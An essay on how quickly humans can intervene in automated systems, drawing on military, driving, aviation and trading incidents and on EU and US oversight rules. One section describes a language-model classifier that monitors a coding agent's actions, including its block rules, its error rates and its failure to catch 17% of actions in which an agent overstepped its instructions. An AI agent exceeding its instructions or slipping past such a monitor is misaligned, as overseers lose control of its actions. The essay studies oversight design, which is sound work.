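She also has to notice for herself when a decision is needed. A permission prompt interrupts the person who must answer it, but someone watching a self-driving car may see nothing wrong for weeks and then have two seconds to brake.

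It is hard to find out beforehand whether an overseer would stop a system in time. Anthropic could plant a dangerous command in a test because the command didn't run when testers approved it, but nobody can safely send a pedestrian in front of a test car to see whether the driver is paying attention. Much of the evidence therefore comes from accident investigations, which often time events to a tenth of a second. They can show how a person failed to stop a system, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the journeys on which the driver braked in time.

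### A minute at the Patriot battery

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent out a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

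Experienced fire commanders make most of their decisions in less than a minute, so the Patriot crew probably had time to decide. They had little chance to learn anything that would have changed the decision. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

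The British board of inquiry also blamed the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was about to hit them, in which case waiting would have been a mistake. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

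Strictly speaking, this crew was in the loop, because they launched the missile themselves. But people who have learned to fire whenever the computer identifies a threat need a reason *not* to fire, which puts them in much the same position as an overseer with a stop button. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) describes the incident as a failure to override the machine.

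In April 2003, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Adding overseers does little to prevent errors if the same data can mislead all of them. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the war. With two such incidents, that implies only about 11 engagements, which is too few to reliably estimate how often crews make this mistake.

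### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

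| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have been expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second |
| about 1 | The operator looked up |
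| 0.2 | An alarm sounded, and the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

For most of the 5.6 seconds it had, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

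Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false detections would make the car brake violently. The delay was also supposed to let the operator take over, but the car didn't warn her when the delay began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than people need to press a button after a shape appears on a screen.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. That rule probably mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 19.3 metres a second. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, its speed at impact would have been

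$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres a second}$$

or about 18 mph. Brakes take a moment to build up force, and the software also limited how sharply they could do so, so the real speed would have been higher. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Drivers need around 7 to 12 seconds to understand an unfamiliar traffic scene, but someone who has been watching the road needs to understand only what has changed. In the inequality that defines real-time control, much of an attentive overseer's $t_{\text{understand}}$ therefore falls before the window opens. The operator in this crash had to understand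 the whole scene with about a second left.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber in March 2019 and later charged Vasquez over the death. *Are Programmers in or out of Control* (2024) treats this as typical of a tendency to hold the users of such systems responsible rather than their developers. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much attention a company can expect from someone whose car nearly always drives itself.

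### How long drivers take to take over

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator took control of the car three seconds after the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The alert prompted her to take over, so she didn't have to spot a hazard herself.

Experiments also suggest that the alert greatly affects how quickly drivers take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared average take-over times from 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when they heard or felt an alert than when they only saw one or got none. They were slower when they were holding a device, looking at something other than the road, or had not yet practised a takeover in the experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

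Drivers were also faster in more urgent situations, so some of the longer times may come from drivers who could have responded sooner but saw no need to hurry.

Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to increase the differences between drivers. Suppose drivers watching the road take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and drivers using a phone take 6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. A designer who allows for two standard deviations above the average has to give the first group 5 seconds of warning and the second group 10, an increase of 5 seconds even though the average rose by only 3.

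Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers can be much slower than these averages, and that the slow outliers are the ones who crash. The meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over. This is longer than the 5 to 8 seconds that made driving considerably safer in simulators. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, so failure to respond no longer counts as consent to carry on. This probably protects the driver more than a few extra seconds would.

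### The four-second pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. Pilots could reverse each push with a switch on the control wheel, or disable the system with two cutout switches.

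Boeing had to show regulators what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the company concluded that pilots could respond within 4 seconds, which helped keep the failure in a category that required less rigorous analysis. But the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and respond in a simulator, and had described the result as "catastrophic". The report also found that Boeing had this evidence in 2012 and did not share it with the Federal Aviation Administration.

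The simulator tests that Boeing used to assess the hazard were also too easy. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause it to move. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also shook the captain's control column and triggered warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on those flights had to work out which of several alarming signs mattered, whereas the simulator pilots had only one problem to recognise, like people in a laboratory who stop when a light turns red.

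On the first flight, Lion Air 610, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain pulled back on the control column within 2 seconds, well inside the time Boeing had assumed, but took 10 seconds to use the switch that reversed the push. MCAS pushed again about 5 seconds after the crew finished reversing the first push. Later in the flight, it pushed more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully towards the end, and never used the cutout switches.

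The crew of the second flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, did find those switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, so they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the stabiliser responded to electric commands from the pilots, which suggests someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

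Premise (3), that fast systems leave too little time for a conscious decision, does not fit these crashes well. The Lion Air crew had minutes, and the captain reacted fast enough. The crew needed to understand what was happening, but each new push gave them more to do while they tried to work it out. The Ethiopian crew stopped the system, but stopping it did not undo what it had already done.

### Watching a system that usually works

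Someone who could respond in two seconds may still fail because she has stopped looking. Psychologists call this automation complacency. The NTSB reviewed the research during its Tempe investigation and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and do worse when failures are rare. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its overseer less likely to notice when it fails.

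Coco reports a related finding from experiments with automated aids. People with an aid did better than people without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it.

This is partly a reasonable response to experience. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap that evening, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. Each uneventful glance makes the next one seem safer, though it is very weak evidence about a danger that occurs once in thousands of trips.

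She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving, but the length of each glance matters more. A one-second glance does little harm if the overseer has 2 to 4 seconds to respond, but a three-second glance can use up all of that time. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds.

Complacency does not fully excuse the operator, who chose to stream a show while she was supposed to be watching the road. But Uber could have made that much harder. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras pointed at the operators. Afterward, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds an alert when the operator looks away for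 several seconds. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem.

Long periods of watching also weaken the skills an overseer needs after she stops the system. A pilot who disables MCAS has to move the stabiliser by hand, and a driver who takes over has to steer. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) warns that people will lose the ability to understand and question complex systems as automation increases. A camera that checks whether an overseer is looking at the road can't measure whether she still knows what to do.

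### People who stopped a system in time

The standard example of successful oversight is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. In 1983, an early-warning system reported incoming US missiles. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war.

Carnegie Council says that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide and that today's automated systems decide in milliseconds. Thirty minutes is roughly a missile's flight time between the United States and the Soviet Union. Petrov himself probably had less, because his superiors would have needed some of that time to respond, but he still had minutes, compared with one minute for the Patriot crew.

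Petrov also had a safer default. His job was to alert the Soviet leadership if the data supported it, so hesitating would not by itself launch a missile. He could prevent a disaster by withholding a confirmation, whereas a driver has to notice the pedestrian and brake. His case is therefore good evidence for keeping a person in the loop when there is time to think, but weak evidence for a stop button.

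A better example is the previous flight of the aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610, when MCAS malfunctioned in the same way with a different crew. This crew also countered several pushes before noticing that the stabiliser was moving without their input. The captain turned the cutout switches off, turned them on again, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned them off for good. The crew then flew to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

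The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, 55 times as long as the 4 seconds Boeing had assumed. They had that long only because they kept reversing what MCAS did. The captain used some of the extra time for a small experiment that showed him which system was at fault.

### Which windows are long enough

These cases and experiments suggest only rough limits, because the incidents are few and the laboratory tasks are easier than most real ones.

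| Time left to intervene | Can a person with a stop button use it? |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 s, as with the alarm in Tempe | No |
| 0.25 to 2 s | Rarely, and only with a practised response to an obvious signal |
| 2 to 5 s, as for an attentive driver in Tempe | Often, if she is already watching and knows what to do |
| 5 to 10 s, as with a request to take over a car | Usually, if an alert calls her back and the situation is simple |
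| About a minute, as at the Patriot battery | Yes, but she may be unable to check whether the machine is right |
| Several minutes or more, as on the Lion Air flight that landed | Yes, if she can limit the damage while she works out the cause |

Premise (3) is true of the first row and close to true of the second. A software agent that deletes a folder in less than a second belongs there, and so does a trading program, which is why exchanges rely on automatic trading halts. When an overseer fails in the last two rows, the cause is usually something else, such as missing information or a misleading display.

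The 2-to-5-second row is the most awkward for system designers. A person can stop a car or a machine in that time, but only if she was already paying attention. She may have to stay attentive for months, and the more reliable the system is, the less likely she is to manage it. A company that relies on her needs to know both how fast she can press the button and how long she looks away.

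## Limits set in advance, delays and automatic stops

A broker can decide the night before how much a trading program may buy, even though nobody can veto its orders one at a time. People have four ways to govern actions that they can't stop individually. They can limit what a system does, where and for how long, delay its actions to lengthen the intervention window, make the actions reversible, or install an automatic stop that applies their rules at machine speed. Financial markets use all four, and regulators have published detailed accounts of how these controls fail.

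### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

A limit blocks an action before it takes effect. Someone picks a number, such as the largest position a firm may hold, and a program checks each new order against it.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, had picked such a number by August 2012 but had not connected it to anything. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains what went wrong. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried the signal that switched it on. The program should have stopped once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count without retesting the rest.

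On 1 August, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over $460 million on them.

Premise (3), that fast systems leave too little time for a conscious decision, was true of each trade but not of the malfunction as a whole. Nobody could have checked almost 1,500 trades a second, but 45 minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a server. Knight's staff also had a warning, because an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the old program in the hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions piling up on a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers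 then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began to run the old program too.

The account that collected these positions had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. An automatic link between the limit and the order system could have stopped the orders at that point.

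US law already required such a link. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Each broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply.

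### The five-second pause in the flash crash

A forced delay postpones an action without blocking it. The best-known example comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares.

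The fund company had set its own limit. Its program targeted sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This would keep the program's share of trading small on an ordinary day, but if panic doubled the volume, it would sell twice as fast.

By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the market, then paused trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

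CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery because it gave traders a chance to supply the missing buy orders. The company has an interest in saying so, but the regulators took a similar view. They wrote that a pause can give people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010). It is impossible to tell from one crash what would have happened without the pause. However, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund company's big selling program ran until 2:51, after prices had started to rise, so the end of its selling did not start the recovery.

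Few people could have reconsidered much during the five-second pause. Many of the new orders probably came from programs, or from traders who were already watching and knew what they wanted to buy. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The next month, the SEC approved a halt that applied across all US stock markets and lasted long enough for a person to read the news and make a phone call. Exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading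 program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Delays help only when waiting is safe. Uber's test car in Tempe also had a forced delay, but its one-second hold on emergency braking postponed the action that could have protected the pedestrian.

### Undoing an action

People can also delay the point of no return by making an action reversible. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they considered erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. This took weeks. Officials could therefore take their time examining trades that nobody could have stopped in time.

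But cancelling a trade affects both the buyer and the seller. Suppose a trader bought shares when the price was lowest and resold them ten minutes later. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she has sold shares she doesn't own. An action becomes harder to undo fairly as more people rely on it. CME Group called for uniform standards, fixed in advance, for cancelling such trades or adjusting their prices.

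Software is often easier to restore. A hospital could set up its systems so that when an agent deletes patient records, they go to a holding folder for 30 days. Staff would then have a month to intervene instead of less than a second, but if nobody notices the deletion until day 31, the records are gone. Restoring them on day 10 would also be too late for a patient who received the wrong drug on day 2 because her doctor couldn't see her allergies.

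### Automatic stops and the people who override them

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use algorithmic trading to automatically block orders outside set price ranges and to cap the value and volume of each order. They must also count how often a trading strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts down and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

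The rules also require people to monitor trading in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of an event, and the firm must have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Knight's average rate of about 1,480 trades a second allows a rough estimate of what each safeguard could achieve. The stopping times in the first three rows of the table are assumptions.

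| How the trading stops | Time | Trades by then |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit blocks further orders | 0.01 s | about 15 |
| An alert arrives after 5 s, and someone presses "kill" 10 s later | 15 s | about 22,000 |
| An alert arrives after 5 s, and someone investigates for a minute first | 65 s | about 96,000 |
| Knight's staff find the fault themselves, as in 2012 | 45 min | over 4 million |

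The kill function can't reverse completed trades, so a firm that relied on it would still be stuck with the 22,000 in the second row.

Automatic stops fail when people set them badly or can dismiss them too easily. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, blocks that the trader could not override stopped $248 billion, and further checks stopped another $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to spread the sell orders over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended most of these orders while they were running. The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, by which time the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and a European share index had briefly fallen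 by about 4%.

Spreading out the sales acted as a forced delay, although its purpose was to get a better price. Without that delay, the trader's 14 minutes would probably have been far too long.

The trader had seen a warning, a single pop-up with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that 65 of the messages concerned hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader could dismiss all the others without reading them, and did. A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk did not.

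In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator published guidance that treats hard blocks, which traders can't dismiss, as mandatory and warnings as strongly recommended, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The regulator also expects firms to collect statistics on how often their limits are triggered and to revise those limits. The guidance is not itself binding but is based on binding EU rules.

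### A classifier that checks an agent's actions

A bank can set a limit in dollars, but no single unit measures the harm a software agent can do. Claude Code therefore relies on the classifier that blocked far more planted commands than the 1,053 human testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files without being checked. It can also edit files inside the user's project unchecked, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the user review the changes. The classifier checks almost everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

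The classifier is itself a language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it checks the action again, reasoning step by step. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off security logs. Then it considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action.

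When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the program ends.

When this mode was new, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, though three blocks in a row might happen sooner because an agent may retry something similar. A person who gets called in therefore usually has good reason to look closely, unlike someone who has to answer every prompt.

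But the classifier also allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. The agent hands over to a person only after repeated blocks, so nobody sees an allowed action beforehand, even if it is disastrous.

### Weapons and the cost of delay

A defensive weapon can have limits on area, time and type of target. Suppose the crew of an interceptor battery let it fire by itself only during the two hours when they expect an attack, and only at objects within 15 kilometres that are heading for their base and falling steeply at more than 250 metres a second. These limits exclude passing aircraft and nearly all helicopters and airliners. The two-hour limit also makes the crew regularly reconsider whether automatic fire is still justified.

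A damaged friendly jet diving towards the base could still meet all three conditions. Even so, narrower criteria for target types might have saved the crew of the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people should exercise most of their control in advance. He considers last-minute human overrides the least reliable safeguard in combat, where time is short and hesitation can be dangerous. He gives the example of a white van that may match a report of a threat. If soldiers wait to study the van and it carries a bomb, people can die because of the delay, but firing too readily kills civilians. Santoro thinks commanders should decide beforehand how to balance these two errors, rather than leaving the decision to a frightened soldier.

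Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose one white van in 1,000 carries a bomb, and a system correctly flags 95% of those vans but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 vans, it will flag about one real threat and 20 harmless vans. A soldier with five seconds probably can't work this out, but a planner with an afternoon can, and can decide that a flag should lead to a roadblock instead of a missile.

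Delay is a good objection to requiring approval for every shot, but not to setting limits in advance. The interceptor crew set its limits before the attack, so the battery loses no time when a missile appears. The objection also doesn't apply when a strike can wait, as it could have for many targets in Gaza.

Santoro also argues that if soldiers can describe the cues they use, engineers can build those cues into a model. However, a soldier can also seek more information. She might radio another unit that searched the van ten minutes ago, which a model can't do unless its designers gave it a way to request that information. A badly chosen threshold would also affect every van, whereas one soldier's poor judgement affects only the vans she sees. Santoro wants operators to watch for patterns that suggest the whole system is failing. This should limit the damage, but a pattern takes several attacks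 to emerge, which is too late to protect the people in the first few vans.

### Is this human control?

The people who set a limit can take as long as they need. Knight's managers could have spent a week discussing the $2 million figure. If they had then connected it to the order system, the limit would have stopped the server in about a second. This satisfies the reasons behind premises (1) and (2), since people would have made a conscious decision with enough time, only earlier and about a whole class of actions. Such a limit can also meet the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control.

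A loss limit gives incomplete control, because it doesn't determine what happens before losses reach it. With one, Knight's managers could have controlled how large the unwanted positions became, but not which shares the server bought. For many purposes the size is what matters, as it was at Knight, where managers badly needed the buying to stop but had no need to choose the shares.

A more serious objection is that limits cover only the cases people foresee. Knight had a control on the price of its orders, but the control did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders that caused the trouble arrived then. Manheim and Homewood make the general point from control theory, which requires a known system and enough feedback. They argue that designing adequate limits becomes impossible if the context changes or nothing restricts what the system may do.

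This objection is much weaker against limits on outcomes than against limits on causes. A working cap on Knight's total positions would have stopped the trading even if nobody had foreseen that a technician would miss a server, just as a cap on total order value would have caught the Citigroup trader's typing error. People only need to foresee the kind of harm, which is usually easier than foreseeing its cause. A company can likewise cap how much an agent spends or how many files it deletes in an hour, but it can't put a number on how misleading an email to a patient may be. It has to describe that harm in words, so its control also depends on how closely the classifier's interpretation matches what the company meant.

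Automatic controls also need oversight. When markets became volatile early in the COVID pandemic, Citigroup raised the limit on one of the controls that suspended live orders. Two years later, nobody had reviewed whether it was still effective. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokers' regulator FINRA, lists similar problems at other firms, including unreasonable thresholds and weak controls over temporary changes.

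People don't have to check a guard at the speed at which it works, so guards don't need an endless chain of other guards. A bank can send a fake $444 billion order through a test copy of its system on a Sunday, see what gets through and spend the next week fixing the faults. This gives the overseer time to deliberate. But the check needs someone who has a reason to run it when nothing has gone wrong, and whose decision to skip it a court could treat as prior fault.

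Competition is harder to deal with. In fast markets, a trader who reacts slightly sooner can buy at a rival's out-of-date price before the rival changes it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the three days before the flash crash, if high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices rose in the next. A firm that adds a check to each order may therefore lose money to rivals that don't. Makers of software agents face milder pressure. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed only 6.6% of real dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic doesn't attribute this choice to competition, but users would probably abandon an agent that stopped at about one in twelve harmless steps.

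A shared rule can remove much of this pressure. The SEC's trading halts apply on every US exchange, so no exchange can attract business by staying open. Every broker with direct access to a market also has to check its orders before sending them. No regulator can impose the same pause on two armies at war, so an army that delays its own weapons risks facing an enemy that doesn't.

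## What the rules demand of overseers, and who is blamed

Regulators can make every stock exchange pause at the same moment, so they could also guarantee every overseer a minimum time to decide, but few have. The clearest exception is the UN regulation on lane-keeping cars, which normally gives drivers at least 10 seconds to take over. The main European and American rules on human oversight set no minimum, and they place most of their duties on the organisations that build and use the systems rather than on the overseer.

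### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
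- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first three items cover what an overseer must know, and the last two cover what an overseer must be able to do. A *safe* halt can require more than switching the system off, because that can leave people in danger, as it did for the Ethiopian Airlines crew whose stabiliser stayed where MCAS had moved it.

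The list doesn't mention time. Perhaps the word "effectively" covers it, since nobody can effectively oversee a system if they can't press its stop button before the harm is done. On this reading, the provider of a very fast system would have to slow it down or find another safeguard, such as limits set in advance. A provider could answer that it only has to supply the tools and that its customer is responsible for staffing. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because the Act separately requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

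Courts have not had to choose between these readings, because Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The EU published an amending law nine days earlier, according to the National Law Review, that postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

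Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the fastest systems. The Act exempts AI used only for military purposes. It also classifies systems mainly by their use, so a software agent that tidies a company's files would probably not count as high-risk, however quickly it deleted them.

### Decisions that a person merely adopts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can demand that a human intervene.

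Under European regulators' guidance, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid explaining the score by saying it had made no decision, and the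 bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

The court therefore looked at how much the outcome depended on the machine, not at whether a person was involved afterwards. This is close to the test for a nominal sign-off, which is whether the overseer would have approved the action whatever it was. By this standard, a longer review isn't always better, because a loan officer could spend an hour on each file and still refuse everyone with a low score.

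But "draws strongly" has no clear boundary. Banks that refuse 99% of low scorers surely draw strongly on the score, but it is much less clear whether banks that refuse 70% do. Article 22 also works best where someone can correct a decision later. A bank can reconsider a loan next week, but the right to human intervention is little use to someone an automated car has already hit.

### How much time a review needs

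The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends that organisations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". The recommendation appears in its technical paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which adopts the four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues and works out what employers must do to meet them. The paper offers no legal interpretation.

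The paper gives no minimum review time, and its example suggests why. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but she needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Any single minimum would be too long for the first task or too short for the second. An operator could also meet a minimum without thinking, for example by waiting with her finger on the key for the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for autonomous weapons.

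The cases the EDPS collected suggest that poor training, pressure from managers and badly chosen targets often limit overseers more than a lack of time does. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people demands to repay welfare benefits, staff were supposed to check each automated notice. Many did not, because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

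Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities. EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or an unfair one. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first.

The paper recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its suggestions. This is a sensible default because an organisation that assumes its reviewers will catch nothing has a reason to fix the system first, and any errors they do catch are an added benefit.

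### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require a person to approve each shot. The phrase has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on circumstances, including the time available. A shorter window can therefore justify less judgment in the moment.

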